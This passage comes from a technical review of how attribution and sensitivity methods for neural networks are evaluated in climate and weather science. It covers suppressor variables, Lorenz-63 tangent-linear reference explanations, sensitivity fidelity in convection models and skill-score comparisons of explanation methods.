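The ocean benchmark's ground truth can also assign contributions to suppressors. For example, suppose the additive function is x₁ − 0.8x₂, and the two cells have unit variance and a correlation of 0.8. The covariance between x₂ and the output is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, so x₂ has no association with the output. The benchmark still gives x₂ a true contribution of −0.8 when its anomaly is 1. A method that followed Haufe's definition perfectly would score lower for leaving x₂ out.

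This helps explain why *XAI-TRIS* seems to contradict the results of Krell and colleagues. Its images contain shapes made of four squares, set against random noise, and Clark and colleagues counted only the shapes' pixels as important. In most cases, the attribution methods scored lower when neighbouring background pixels were correlated than when they were independent. A network can use a correlated background pixel to remove noise from a nearby shape, but the scoring counts any credit given to that pixel as a mistake. In some tasks with correlated backgrounds, a simple edge detector beat nearly all of the attribution methods.

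The comparison between backgrounds isn't completely fair, because Clark and colleagues also changed the strength of the shapes to keep the tasks solvable. In the task with moving shapes, for example, the shapes made up 57.5% of the mixture with independent noise and 37.5% with correlated noise. The fainter shapes may account for part of the drop.

Haufe's definition gives only a necessary condition for importance and doesn't quantify it. On a climate map it may also exclude very few cells, because an irrelevant cell that is correlated with a relevant one will usually be associated with the target too.

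Checking inputs one at a time can also miss interactions. Suppose the target is the product of two independent inputs, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. Knowing one input doesn't help predict the target, but knowing both determines it exactly. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, accept for this reason that one-at-a-time association is not enough. They propose a version of Shapley values that uses a diagram of which variables cause which. In their example of a diabetes test, ordinary Shapley values make a large breakfast appear to lower the chance of diabetes, because the breakfast is another explanation for high blood sugar. Their version gives the breakfast no importance. To use it, a climate scientist would have to know the causal links between ocean regions, which are often what the scientist is trying to discover.

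### Bright pixels

A newer experiment from the same group suggests that attributions may depend more on how an input looks than on whether it is informative. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, and varied which training images had a translucent watermark. In one version, the watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped predict the label. In another it appeared on half of each, and in a third it was absent from the training images.

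The networks trained with the useful watermark relied on it. Their accuracy score, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where the watermark was no longer a clue. But the attribution maps barely reflected this reliance. All five methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance in all three versions. Whether a test image had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this importance, but whether the watermark had been a clue or evenly distributed in training explained only 2% to 3%.

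They then reversed the colour scale so that dark pixels had high values. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks performed about as well. With Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and the epsilon rule of LRP, however, the watermark now tended to lower the area's importance instead of raising it. The attributions apparently depended on the size of the input values.

The choice of baseline may explain much of this. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline compares the photograph with a black image, but once the colours are reversed, zero means white, so the comparison is with a white image. The researchers also took absolute values before averaging. If watermark pixels contributing +5 and −5 cancel out, the watermark has no overall effect on the prediction but still gets a high importance score. Adding up the signed attributions would have been a better test of whether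 the watermark influenced the prediction.

These objections don't help a user who sees a bright watermark on the map and concludes that the network has learned to rely on it. The same mistake is easy to make with the large anomalies of a strong El Niño. The pattern correlations on the ocean benchmark are less vulnerable because they take signs into account. Multiplying the anomalies by random slopes, equally likely to be positive or negative, would score about zero on average.

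### True to the model or to the data

Giving credit to a suppressor is defensible, because the model x₁ − x₂ does subtract x₂, and a method that gave x₂ no credit would leave out part of the calculation. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right attribution depends on whether the user wants to understand a particular model or the process that produced the data.

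*Interventional* Shapley values are calculated by filling in absent inputs without regard to the inputs present, as in KernelSHAP, while *observational* values take the inputs present into account. Only interventional values guarantee zero credit for an input that the model ignores. In a model of mortality that didn't include body mass index, observational values still gave it credit, because it is correlated with inputs such as waist size.

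Chen and colleagues tested both interventional and observational values on a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. Setting the inputs with the highest interventional values to their averages reduced the predicted risk much faster than doing the same with observational values. This is nearly guaranteed for a linear model, since the interventional value equals the change that the replacement causes. They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Observational values identified more of those 40 genes, because they spread credit among correlated genes when the model used only one of them.

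Observational values would also remove the disagreement between the two-cell networks. If the cells are perfectly correlated and both anomalies are 1, knowing either one is enough to predict the output of 3.5. Whichever cell comes first gets 3.5 and the other gets nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each cell 1.75, for both 3x₁ + 0.5x₂ and 1.75x₁ + 1.75x₂. However, the map no longer shows which cells a particular network uses. Observational values are also much harder to calculate, and they don't solve the suppressor problem, since x₂ still gets credit in the El Niño example.

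Chen and colleagues consider explanations that are true to the model the best choice for most uses. That seems right for finding faults in a forecasting network, but it isn't enough for discovering what drives the climate. Clark and colleagues point out that combining a model with statistical tests of each input on its own can separate informative inputs from suppressors. On a climate map, this could be as simple as plotting each cell's association with the target next to the attribution map. If a region has a large attribution but no association, the network is probably using it to remove noise or in interaction with another region. A region with a strong association but no attribution may be one that the network could have used instead.

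## Reference explanations from the Lorenz-63 equations

In the synthetic ocean data, no cell changes the effect of another, and one map doesn't develop into the next. In a weather forecast, winds, temperature and moisture act on one another the whole time, so a method could do well on the ocean data and badly there. Higgs and colleagues tested seven explanation methods on a system that has both interactions and dynamics but is simple enough to have exact derivatives. The Lorenz-63 system consists of three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a drastically simplified model of a fluid heated from below:

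dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − βz

Here x stands for the strength of the circulation, y for the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and z for how far the vertical temperature profile departs from a straight line. The constants are σ = 10, ρ = 28 and β = 8/3.

The products xz and xy make the inputs interact, which an additive function can't represent. For example, a larger x pushes y up when z is below 28 and down when z is above 28.

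With these constants, the state never settles or repeats. It circles one point for a while, then crosses over and circles another, tracing a shape like a butterfly's two wings. This shape is the system's *attractor*, and each wing is a *lobe*. The system is chaotic, so tiny differences between two starting states eventually grow until the forecasts are unrelated. The growth is uneven. Neighbouring states on a lobe stay close for some time, but in the corridor between the lobes, a small change in x or y can determine which lobe the state enters next.

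### The network and the tangent-linear model

The network takes x, y and z as input and forecasts their values 0.25 time units ahead, which is 25 steps of the numerical solution. It has three hidden layers of 128, 64 and 64 ReLU neurons. Higgs and colleagues trained it on 64% of a 200,000-step simulation, and it reached an R² of 0.9999 on the part they kept for testing.

Since the equations are known, they could also calculate the derivative of the true forecast without using the network. The tool for this is the *tangent-linear model*, which follows a small change in the starting state through the forecast. If δx, δy and δz are the changes in the three variables, they develop as

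dδx/dt = σ(δy − δx)

dδy/dt = (ρ − z)δx − δy − xδz

dδz/dt = yδx + xδy − βδz

The values of x, y and z come from the forecast. Running the model three times, changing a different starting variable each time, gives nine sensitivities, one for each pairing of a forecast variable with a starting variable.

Weather centres have long used tangent-linear models in data assimilation, which adjusts a forecast's starting state to fit observations. They also use the *adjoint*, which computes the sensitivity of one forecast quantity to all the inputs in a single backward run. In a neural network, backpropagation is equivalent to running the adjoint. *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025), a study of a network that forecasts directly from weather observations, notes that differentiating a network forward is equivalent to running a tangent-linear model. The network's gradient therefore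 consists of the same nine sensitivities as the tangent-linear model, and the two can be compared number by number.

### One reference for each family of methods

Higgs and colleagues built three references by putting the true derivative into the formulas of existing explanation methods.

- The **tangent-linear reference** is the derivative itself. It matches the gradient.
- The **state-weighted reference** multiplies each sensitivity by the input's value. It matches Input×Gradient and LRP.
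- The **path-integrated reference** averages each sensitivity along a straight line from a baseline to the state, then multiplies by the input's total change. It matches Integrated Gradients and Shapley values.

The network's inputs are standardised, so an input of zero corresponds to the long-term mean, roughly (0, 0, 23.5). The mean is also the baseline for Integrated Gradients and Shapley values.

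The point at the centre of one lobe, (8.49, 8.49, 27), shows how much the references can differ. A state that starts exactly there stays there, so we can work out the derivative by hand. The table gives the reference explanations for the forecast of z.

| Input | Departure from the mean | Sensitivity of forecast z | State-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 8.49 | −0.08 | −0.72 |
| y | 8.49 | 0.77 | 6.51 |
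| z | 3.5 | −0.78 | −2.74 |
| Sum | | not meaningful | 3.05 |

The variables y and z matter equally when judged by sensitivity, but y matters more than twice as much as z when judged by the state-weighted values. The forecast of z is 27 from the lobe's centre and about 12.1 from the mean state. The path-integrated values differ from both other measures because they must add up to the difference between these forecasts, 14.9. The state-weighted values add up to only about a fifth of that difference, because they apply the slopes at the lobe's centre to the whole distance from the mean.

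### Four scores

Higgs and colleagues calculated every explanation and every reference at 500 states on the attractor, with nine numbers per state, and compared them in four ways.

- **Sign agreement** is the share of numbers with the right sign. It leaves out zeros and the smallest quarter of the reference values, whose signs are mostly numerical noise.
- **Dominant-variable accuracy** is how often the explanation and the reference agree on the most influential input. Guessing would give one in three.
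- **Rank correlation** measures whether the explanation puts the three inputs in the right order of importance. With three inputs and no ties, it can only be 1, ½, −½ or −1 at a single state, so only the average over many states is informative.
- **Magnitude correlation** is the Pearson correlation between all 4,500 absolute values in the explanation and those in the reference.

Each family of methods scored highest against its own reference. Excluding the alpha-1-beta-0 rule of LRP, the magnitude correlation was 0.86 to 0.99 against a family's own reference and 0.19 to 0.33 against another family's. The gap in sign agreement was smaller, with 0.90 to 1.00 against a family's own reference and 0.65 to 0.76 against another's.

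Higgs and colleagues explain the mismatched sign scores by saying that the Lorenz equations fix the sign of every sensitivity, but this can't be right in general. The equations are symmetric under reversing the signs of x and y together, so the sensitivity of forecast x to z is −0.47 at the centre of one lobe and +0.47 at the centre of the other. A more likely reason is that the two attribution references share the same departure from the mean as a factor, which gives them many of the same signs.

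The scores also miss different errors. An explanation with every sign reversed would get a perfect magnitude correlation, while sign agreement could be perfect even if every magnitude were wrong. Higgs and colleagues sensibly advise reading the four scores together.

They also correlated the network's explanations with one another. The epsilon and gamma rules of LRP had a correlation of 0.95 with Input×Gradient. The alpha-1-beta-0 explanation reached only 0.68, or 0.50 when signs were ignored, even though it used that rule only in the penultimate layer and the epsilon rule everywhere else. The epsilon rule's high correlation is expected because the rule approximates Input×Gradient in a ReLU network.

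### Whether the references test the methods or the network

The high scores within families are weaker evidence for the methods than they look. Automatic differentiation computes the network's gradient exactly, so any difference between that gradient and the tangent-linear reference comes from the network's error. The same is true of Input×Gradient, because the gradient and its reference are multiplied by the same input values, and of Integrated Gradients, apart from the error of using a finite number of steps along the path. If the network had learned the forecast perfectly, all three methods would score 1 even if they were poor explanations.

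At the centre of the lobe, for example, Input×Gradient's attributions account for about 3 units of a 14.9-unit difference. In the additive three-cell function, the corresponding mistake gave cell A 4 instead of 3 and lowered the method's score. In the Lorenz test, the reference contains the same mistake, so Input×Gradient matches it and gets a perfect score.

LRP and Shapley values are partial exceptions because their formulas differ from those of their references. Their scores mix the network's error with the difference between the formulas, and the two can't be separated using the scores alone. For Shapley values, this was avoidable. Eight runs of the Lorenz equations per state, one for each choice of which of the three inputs take their actual values, would have given exact Shapley values for the true forecast.

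Miró-Nicolau and colleagues similarly criticise an earlier benchmark, designed around LIME, for depending on one technique and assuming that its explanations are correct. Higgs and colleagues avoid this assumption by treating each reference as a ground truth for its own family only. The thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) supports this position, arguing that some predictions have more than one ground-truth explanation. Shapley values, for instance, have a different target from methods that look for the smallest set of inputs sufficient for the prediction.

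That is a fair answer to the charge of circularity, but it means users can't rely on the Lorenz references to choose a family. The references are much better suited to testing networks. They come from the equations alone, so a low score for the gradient is direct evidence that the network responds to changes in its input differently from the real system.

### What a different baseline does

Changing the baseline altered the pattern of importance across the whole attractor. With the mean state as the baseline, Integrated Gradients assigned roughly equal importance to the two lobes. Higgs and colleagues then used an extreme state at the far edge of the left lobe as the baseline. Importance fell almost to zero for states near it and grew toward the right lobe, although the network and the method were the same.

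For Shapley values, they also replaced the mean baseline with a set of real states close to the one they were explaining. The pattern then resembled the gradient's, with x and y most important in the corridor. This makes sense because, over a short distance, an attribution is roughly the slope times a small step. They made these comparisons by inspecting the maps and did not score the results from the new baselines against a reference.

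The maps with the mean baseline add up each input's absolute attributions over all three forecast variables, and on that measure y is the most important input. Much of its importance comes from its effect on the forecast of z, as in the example at the lobe's centre, but only the separate maps for each forecast variable show this.

### Explanations where the forecast is best

Higgs and colleagues claim that the network's explanations match the physics least where its forecasts are best. Their evidence is indirect, because they compare explanation error and forecast error each with a third quantity but not with each other.

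The third quantity is *anisotropy*. Over 0.25 time units, the tangent-linear model turns a tiny ball of starting states into an ellipsoid, stretching it in some directions and squeezing it in others. Anisotropy is the length of the ellipsoid's longest axis divided by that of its shortest.

Explanation error is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the nine numbers of an explanation and those of its matched reference, so two explanations with the same pattern have an error of 0 whatever their scale. For six of the seven methods, this error fell as anisotropy rose, with rank correlations between −0.46 and −0.80. The seventh, alpha-1-beta-0, had a correlation of 0.24. The network's forecast error rose with anisotropy, with a correlation of 0.23. Forecasts therefore tend to be worse in the corridor than on the lobes, while explanations tend to be better.

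A correlation of 0.23 is weak, since it means anisotropy accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the ranking of forecast errors. The p-value is tiny, about 10⁻³⁸, because the sample has 3,000 states, not because the relationship is strong. Anisotropy's correlations with explanation error (−0.80) and forecast error (0.23) also don't determine the correlation between the two errors, which could be anywhere from −0.77 to 0.40. Plotting the two errors against each other at the same states would show directly how they are related, and the code is public.

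#### Strongly directional derivatives are easier to match

Explanation error might also fall with anisotropy for a simpler reason. Any small volume of states in the Lorenz system shrinks at the same rate, σ + 1 + β = 13.67, which depends only on the constants. After 0.25 time units, the ellipsoid always has 3.3% of the ball's volume. Because this volume is fixed, a very elongated ellipsoid must have a long axis as well as a short one, so high anisotropy goes with large sensitivities.

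Cosine similarity penalises an error of a given size less when the true values are large. At the centre of a lobe, the anisotropy is about 38, and the nine sensitivities have an overall size (the square root of the sum of their squares) of 1.5. At the origin, the anisotropy is about 7,000 and the overall size is 21.7. Suppose the network's sensitivities are off by the same amount, 0.5, in both places, in a direction unrelated to the true pattern. The explanation error is then 0.05 at the lobe's centre and 0.0003 at the origin, nearly 200 times smaller. The origin lies off the attractor, so this example exaggerates the contrast, but the effect should be present in the corridor too.

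The direction of greatest stretching also largely determines the cosine similarity. At the origin, the axes of the ellipsoid are 21.7, 0.5 and 0.003 times the radius of the ball, so a network that set the two smaller ones to zero would still have a cosine similarity above 0.999.

Some of the results of Higgs and colleagues fit this account. Even when they compared each of the two attribution families with the wrong references, those of the other family, the error fell as anisotropy rose, with correlations of −0.55 to −0.61. But the trend was flat or slightly reversed when they compared attributions with the plain derivative, or the gradient with the attribution references. High anisotropy seems to reduce the error only when the two sets of numbers already have much the same pattern.

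A simple control would show how much of the trend comes from geometry. It would add random errors of the same size to the true derivative at every state and measure how steeply the explanation error falls with anisotropy. If the explanation error falls as steeply as it did for the network, the trend is not evidence about what the network has learned.

Higgs and colleagues conclude from the good agreement in the corridor that the network has learned the local dynamics there, but the cosine is not enough evidence for that. Their interpretation of the lobes is more convincing. Errors grow slowly there, so many networks with the wrong sensitivities would forecast almost equally well, and an accurate forecast is little evidence that the sensitivities are right.

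### Accurate networks with the wrong derivatives

Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024) give better support for the broader conclusion that an accurate forecast doesn't guarantee correctly learned dynamics. In *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, they trained networks to reproduce the Lorenz-63 equations. One network had an average error below 5% on 8,000 test states, yet over a long simulation it produced paths unlike those of the real system.

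They traced the failure to the derivatives, using *Lyapunov exponents*, the average rates at which small changes grow or shrink. The true system's exponents are about 0.9, zero and about −14.5. The network got the positive exponent roughly right but the large negative one wrong. When Park and colleagues added the true derivative to the training target, the combined error in the exponents fell from 9.7 to 0.01, while the error in the equations stayed about the same.

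The shrinking direction is probably hard to learn because the attractor is extremely thin in that direction. Real trajectories hardly vary along it, so the training data contain little information about what a change in that direction would do. Correlated grid cells cause the same difficulty.

Correct derivatives at the states in the training data may not be enough either. Kang, Nguyen and Bui-Thanh (2026), in *Second-order consistency for learning chaotic dynamics via randomized Jacobian matching*, point out that training on them doesn't control how the derivative changes away from those states. This matters for Integrated Gradients, whose path from the mean state runs largely through states the system never visits. The problem is easy to detect in Lorenz-63, where the second derivatives of the equations are constant because the only nonlinear terms are two products of variables. When Kang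 and colleagues trained networks to match the derivative at randomly shifted states as well, the networks recovered these constant second derivatives and had more accurate long-term statistics.

Image classifiers can have the same fault. In one test from *AttributionLab* (2023), a network classified synthetic images with 100% accuracy using only features in the corner, not the central ones that the designers intended as the ground truth.

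### From three variables to thousands

Higgs and colleagues describe Lorenz-63 as a best case. The attractor has only three variables and is covered by about 128,000 training samples, so almost every state the network will be given is close to one in the training data. No weather model has such complete training coverage. A three-variable system also can't be used to test whether a method blurs a weather front, spreads credit over neighbouring cells or becomes too computationally demanding to run. The reference explanations are exact only because the equations define the entire system.

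A larger experiment avoids some of these limits. Lorenz-63 is a heavily truncated model of Rayleigh–Bénard convection, the motion of a fluid between a warm lower plate and a cool upper one. In *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) simulated this convection in two dimensions on a 128 × 64 grid. Each cell has a temperature and two velocity components, so each state contains about 25,000 numbers. They trained four kinds of network on the same 50 simulations and tested them on 20 more. All four forecast well, with average relative errors below about 12% after 100 steps.

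They then computed how the average temperature in a small region 20 steps ahead depended on the earlier states, and compared each network's sensitivities with those of an adjoint built from the simulation's equations.

| Network | Rank by forecast accuracy | Average cosine similarity | Average relative error of the sensitivities |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | 0.3 | about 2 |
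| AFNO | 3 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| FNO | 4 | 0.3 | about 2 |

Three of the four networks had a higher relative error than a map of zeros, which would have an error of 1. The network with the second-best forecasts matched the adjoint no better than the one with the worst. The adjoint sensitivity formed a continuous band along the path that warm or cool fluid would take to the region. In the Swin Transformer's map, this band broke into patches of mixed sign.

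This is stronger evidence than the trend in Lorenz-63 because all four networks had to match the same derivatives at the same states, so differences in how easy a derivative is to match can't explain why one network did better than another. Chen and colleagues also tested whether the errors came from the networks or the method. They slightly changed the starting states, ran each network again and found that its gradient closely predicted its own response. The gradients therefore described the networks correctly, but the networks had learned the wrong responses. The best forecaster also had the best sensitivities, so forecast skill was of some use as a guide, but four networks are too few to say how reliable it is.

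Nobody has the exact equations for global weather models, so the reference has to be the adjoint of a conventional model, which has errors of its own. The results so far are mixed. In slides on *Machine Learning Forecast Sensitivity*, Doyle and Lloveras (2026) report correlations of 0.7 or more between the sensitivities of machine-learning models and conventional adjoints, over more than 100 cases and forecasts of about 48 hours. In *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation*, Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2024) examined GraphCast and NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with learned components. According to Higgs and colleagues, the group's 2026 results showed that GraphCast kept a spurious sensitivity at the location of the original change and lacked the expected structure upstream, while NeuralGCM's sensitivities were noisy from one height to the next.

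Real forecasts also involve a difficulty that Lorenz-63 leaves out. A talk at a European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts workshop argues that networks trained to minimise squared error learn to predict the average outcome, and so suppress the growing disturbances that make weather chaotic. The Lorenz network has almost no uncertainty to average over, because it receives the complete state and forecasts only a short time ahead. Its good agreement in the unstable corridor is therefore no evidence against this argument.

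These comparisons with weather models cover only sensitivities. A path-integrated reference for attributions would need the conventional adjoint at every step between the baseline and the actual weather. Those steps include states the conventional model was not designed to simulate, such as two half-strength storms.

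## Disagreement on real predictions and how to judge it

Researchers can compare a weather network's sensitivities with those of a conventional weather model, but most climate networks have no such counterpart. If two attribution methods produce different maps for the same prediction, a scientist has to choose between them, or reconcile them, without a reference.

### How often methods disagree

The only survey figures here come from outside climate science. Krishna and co-workers (2022) interviewed people who use explanation methods in various fields, and 84% had met conflicting explanations in their daily work. In the group's online study of how people resolve such conflicts, people in 86% of the responses either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*,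 cite both figures to argue that climate scientists rely too heavily on attribution maps.

These percentages are shares of people and responses, not of predictions, so they don't show how often two methods conflict on a given map. The climate studies don't provide a field-wide rate either, because each examines only one or two networks. Their results range from broad agreement to direct contradiction.

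Ham and co-workers (2023) found agreement between attribution methods. They trained a convolutional network to estimate a year's global mean air temperature from precipitation maps, then masked one patch at a time and recorded the effect on the prediction. According to Higgs and colleagues, trends in this effect revealed hotspot regions and showed that day-to-day variability in rainfall influenced the prediction. SHAP and Integrated Gradients gave consistent results, which Higgs and colleagues take as a sign that the findings don't depend on the technique. That seems fair, but occlusion, SHAP and Integrated Gradients must agree whenever they share a baseline and the network's response is close to additive. Using patches and long-term trends also averages out much of the cell-by-cell noise that makes methods differ.

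In *Evaluating the Trustworthiness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, Hoffman, Mazloff and colleagues (2025) trained a convolutional network to predict Arctic sea ice velocity one day ahead from the day's wind and the previous day's ice velocity and concentration. To judge whether they could trust *global* LRP, which combines the LRP maps of many predictions, they checked its agreement with established explanation methods and with the variance explained by a linear regression. Higgs and colleagues report that LRP highlighted patterns consistent with known drivers of ice motion, such as wind.

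The regression is the more useful comparison because it doesn't depend on any attribution method. But it can't settle every conflict. Wind pushes the ice, so yesterday's ice velocity already contains information about the wind. A regression and a network may therefore predict equally well but attribute different shares of the prediction to each. The LRP version that Hoffman and colleagues used, with the alpha-1-beta-0 rule in the convolutional layers and the epsilon rule elsewhere, also discards some opposing evidence, which matters because velocity can be positive or negative.

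The contradictory maps for the simulated year 2068, mentioned at the start, came from DeepSHAP and the z rule of LRP. Bommer and colleagues found that the two methods agreed in Australia and around Antarctica but gave opposite signs elsewhere. The maps differed in the North Atlantic, the region of most interest because an earlier study had concluded that a cooling patch there helps a network recognise every decade.

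### Why two maps differ

Some disagreements arise because the methods measure different things. In the Lorenz experiment, the gradient's correlation with Input×Gradient and the LRP rules was between −0.08 and 0.02, over 500 states and with the same network. The gradient measures sensitivity, while the others estimate contributions, so the near-zero correlation does not indicate a fault. The maps would seem to contradict each other almost completely only if they were all read as measures of "importance".

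A difference in baseline can have the same effect, but it probably doesn't explain the 2068 maps. Bommer and colleagues gave DeepSHAP a baseline of zeros, which is also the implicit baseline of the z rule. (The appendix to their paper describes the z rule with a formula for inputs with fixed limits, which has another baseline. Their main text treats the rule as equivalent to Input×Gradient.)

The more likely cause is that the z rule uses the network's slope at the actual anomaly, while DeepSHAP uses average slopes between the baseline and the anomaly. Suppose a cell's effect on the output rises by 1 as its anomaly goes from 0 to 1, then falls by 0.5 as the anomaly goes from 1 to 2. At an anomaly of 2, the cell has contributed +0.5, but the slope is −0.5, so the z rule gives 2 × (−0.5) = −1. A network that identifies decades may well respond this way, because warming should be evidence for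 the 2060s only up to a point, and further warming should favour the 2070s.

Changing how the inputs were grouped caused the most dramatic reversal in explanations. Before their work on synthetic oceans, Krell and colleagues studied FogNet, a three-dimensional convolutional network that predicts coastal fog. Its input is a stack of 384 maps, called channels, and 108 of them describe the thermodynamic profile of the lower atmosphere. Forecasters use the way this profile changes with height to predict fog. Krell and colleagues explained the network with its inputs grouped at several levels of detail, the coarsest of which had five groups based on physical similarity. Depending on the grouping, the explanations could describe the network's behaviour in opposite ways.

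A made-up fog network shows how this can happen without any error in the method. Suppose its inputs are ten profile channels and a surface reading, all equal to 1, and it outputs the largest profile value plus 0.3 times the surface reading. Setting any one profile channel to zero changes nothing, because the other nine are still 1. Setting the surface reading to zero lowers the output by 0.3, so only the surface reading seems to matter when inputs are tested one at a time. Setting the whole profile to zero lowers the output by 1, which makes the profile more than three times as important as the surface reading.

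The reversal can also go the other way. If a network subtracts a temperature anomaly of 4 at one height from an anomaly of 5 at another, the separate contributions are −4 and 5, but the pair contributes only 1. Krell and colleagues conclude that each grouping tests something different about the network. They recommend comparing several groupings, because the level at which the explanations start to differ gives a clue to the scale of the patterns the network uses.

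The remaining disagreements come from faults in the methods, such as losing the sign of an attribution or assigning no attribution to inputs that are zero, both of which affected the atmospheric river maps. It makes sense to ask which method is better only for these disagreements. Differences between retrained networks can't explain why two methods disagree when both are applied to the same network.

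### Ten scores that need no true map

Bommer and colleagues compared methods by scoring properties that a good explanation should have. Their data came from 40 climate simulations of the years 1920 to 2080. Each annual temperature map has 13,680 cells, each standardised separately. The networks assigned a probability to each of 20 decades. Averaging the decades' central years, weighted by these probabilities, gave an estimate of the year.

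A fully connected network and a small convolutional network with one convolutional layer were trained and had similar accuracy on test maps (67% and 71%), with typical errors of 5.1 and 4.5 years. Differences in accuracy are therefore less likely to have caused the differences in the scores.

The comparison covered nine methods for the fully connected network and added a composite LRP rule for the convolutional one. The two methods that are new here are NoiseGrad, which averages the gradient over copies of the network with slightly altered weights, and FusionGrad, which adds noise to both the weights and the input. Together with the gradient and Smooth Gradient, they make up the sensitivity methods.

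There were two scores for each of five properties. Since the scores have different scales, Bommer and colleagues converted them to *skill scores*, which weather forecasters have long used. If q is a method's score and r is the score of a random map, the skill is

1 − q/r when a perfect score is 0, and (q − r)/(1 − r) when a perfect score is 1.

A skill of 1 is perfect, and a skill of 0 is no better than the random map. Each result is an average over 50 explained maps, so the error bars show variation between maps, not between retrained networks.

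#### Robustness

A robust explanation changes little when the input changes a little. Both robustness scores are calculated after adding slight noise to the input ten times. The *Local Lipschitz Estimate* is the largest ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input, and *Average Sensitivity* is the average change in the explanation relative to the size of the input.

On the fully connected network, every method had a skill between 0.85 and 0.93. These scores are less impressive than they sound, because Bommer and colleagues used a new random map as the reference for each noisy input. Any method whose maps stay roughly the same will easily beat that reference.

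#### Faithfulness

The *ROAD* score comes from the deletion test described at the start. The test replaces the highest-ranked cells with noisy values interpolated from their neighbours, which makes the deletion less obvious than setting the cells to zero.

*Faithfulness Correlation* uses the sizes of the attributions as well as their order. It replaces 40 random cells, then records the drop in the output and the sum of those cells' attributions. It repeats this 50 times, and the score is the correlation between the drops and the sums.

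Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and the z rule did best, with skills of up to 0.6. The alpha-1-beta-0 rule reached at most 0.42. The sensitivity methods did worse still and had some negative skills on Faithfulness Correlation. That score is designed for contributions, but sensitivity methods estimate slopes, which have the opposite sign to the contributions wherever the anomaly is negative.

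The replacement values also complicate the comparison between attribution methods. For Faithfulness Correlation, Bommer and colleagues drew them from the range 0 to 1, so their average was 0.5, while the attribution methods used a baseline of zero. They warn that faithfulness scores depend strongly on this choice.

#### Complexity

These scores are better for explanations that concentrate on a few cells. *Complexity* is the entropy of the cells' shares of the total absolute attribution, and lower is better. *Sparseness* is the Gini index, a measure of inequality. With four cells, it is 0 if their attributions are equal and 0.75 if one cell has all the attribution. This maximum approaches 1 on larger maps.

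All the methods' maps were about as spread out as random maps when measured by entropy. Sparseness separated the methods better, with skills reaching 0.47, and the attribution methods scored higher on it than the sensitivity methods.

Part of that advantage may come simply from multiplying slopes by anomalies. If the two follow independent bell curves centred on zero, a map of the slopes alone has a Sparseness skill of about 0.12. A map of the product has a skill of about 0.35, because only a few cells have both a steep slope and a large anomaly. Input×Gradient would therefore look more concise than the gradient even on a network that had learned nothing.

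#### Localisation

Localisation measures whether the highest attributions fall in a region chosen in advance, here the North Atlantic between 20°N and 60°N. *Top-K* is the share of the map's top 10% of cells by attribution that lie in the region. *Relevance Rank Accuracy* is the same share calculated over as many top cells as the region contains.

All the methods had low skill, at most 0.33 for Top-K. Bommer and colleagues suspect that the region had the wrong size or location. Its size does limit Top-K, because the region has roughly 600 cells and the top 10% of the map has 1,368. Even a map that ranked every North Atlantic cell first would score about 0.44, which is a skill of about 0.41. Relevance Rank Accuracy has no such limit but was also low.

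The choice of region is also a problem, because Labe and Barnes, whose 2021 study supplied the task, had used LRP to identify the North Atlantic. Treating that region as the right answer assumes that LRP, one of the methods being compared, was correct on a similar network.

#### Randomisation

The *Model Parameter Randomisation Test* turns the weight randomisation of Adebayo and colleagues into a score, the average correlation between the maps from before and after randomisation. *Random Logit* keeps the network unchanged but explains a different decade, chosen at random. A good explanation should change in both cases. The reference is a map that never changes, so the skill is 1 minus the average correlation.

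When the weights changed, skills ranged from 0.58 to 0.99, and the sensitivity methods did best. Random Logit skills ranged from 0.1 to 0.58. Bommer and colleagues point out that neighbouring decades have similar temperature maps, so the explanations for those decades should be partly alike. They add that Random Logit is better suited to sharply separated classes.

The alpha-1-beta-0 rule came last on both. Its Random Logit skill of 0.1 means that its maps for two decades had a correlation of about 0.9. The same fault made its maps for a cat and a spaniel practically identical.

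### How the rankings depend on the network

To compare the two networks, Bommer and colleagues kept one score for each property.

| Property and score | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness (Local Lipschitz Estimate) | All methods close together | Lower overall; composite LRP best |
| Faithfulness (ROAD) | Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and z rule lead | Same leaders; composite LRP and DeepSHAP weaker |
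| Complexity (Sparseness) | Attribution methods slightly ahead | Same, except for alpha-1-beta-0 |
| Localisation (Top-K) | Alpha-1-beta-0 best | FusionGrad best, alpha-1-beta-0 second to last, composite LRP last |
| Randomisation (weights) | Sensitivity methods lead | Sensitivity methods lead |

Faithfulness and randomisation results were broadly the same in both networks, but robustness, complexity and localisation results depended on the network's design. Adding noise to the input, as Smooth Gradient and FusionGrad do, made sensitivity maps more robust for the convolutional network but made no real difference for the fully connected one. Bommer and colleagues relate such differences to what the networks learn. The convolutional network's maps highlighted clusters of cells, while the fully connected network's maps could change from one cell to the next.

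A ranking from one network therefore poorly predicts the ranking from another, at least for these three properties. The smaller network also has only one convolutional layer, so its results are weak evidence about the deep networks where noisy gradients are supposed to be worst.

Bommer and colleagues suggest that researchers decide which properties their task requires, calculate the skill scores and choose a method accordingly. For the fully connected network they chose the z rule. In its map for 2068, the network appeared to rely heavily on the North Atlantic cooling. They also advise adding a sensitivity method such as Smooth Gradient, because the z rule did less well on randomisation.

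### Comparison with the known answers

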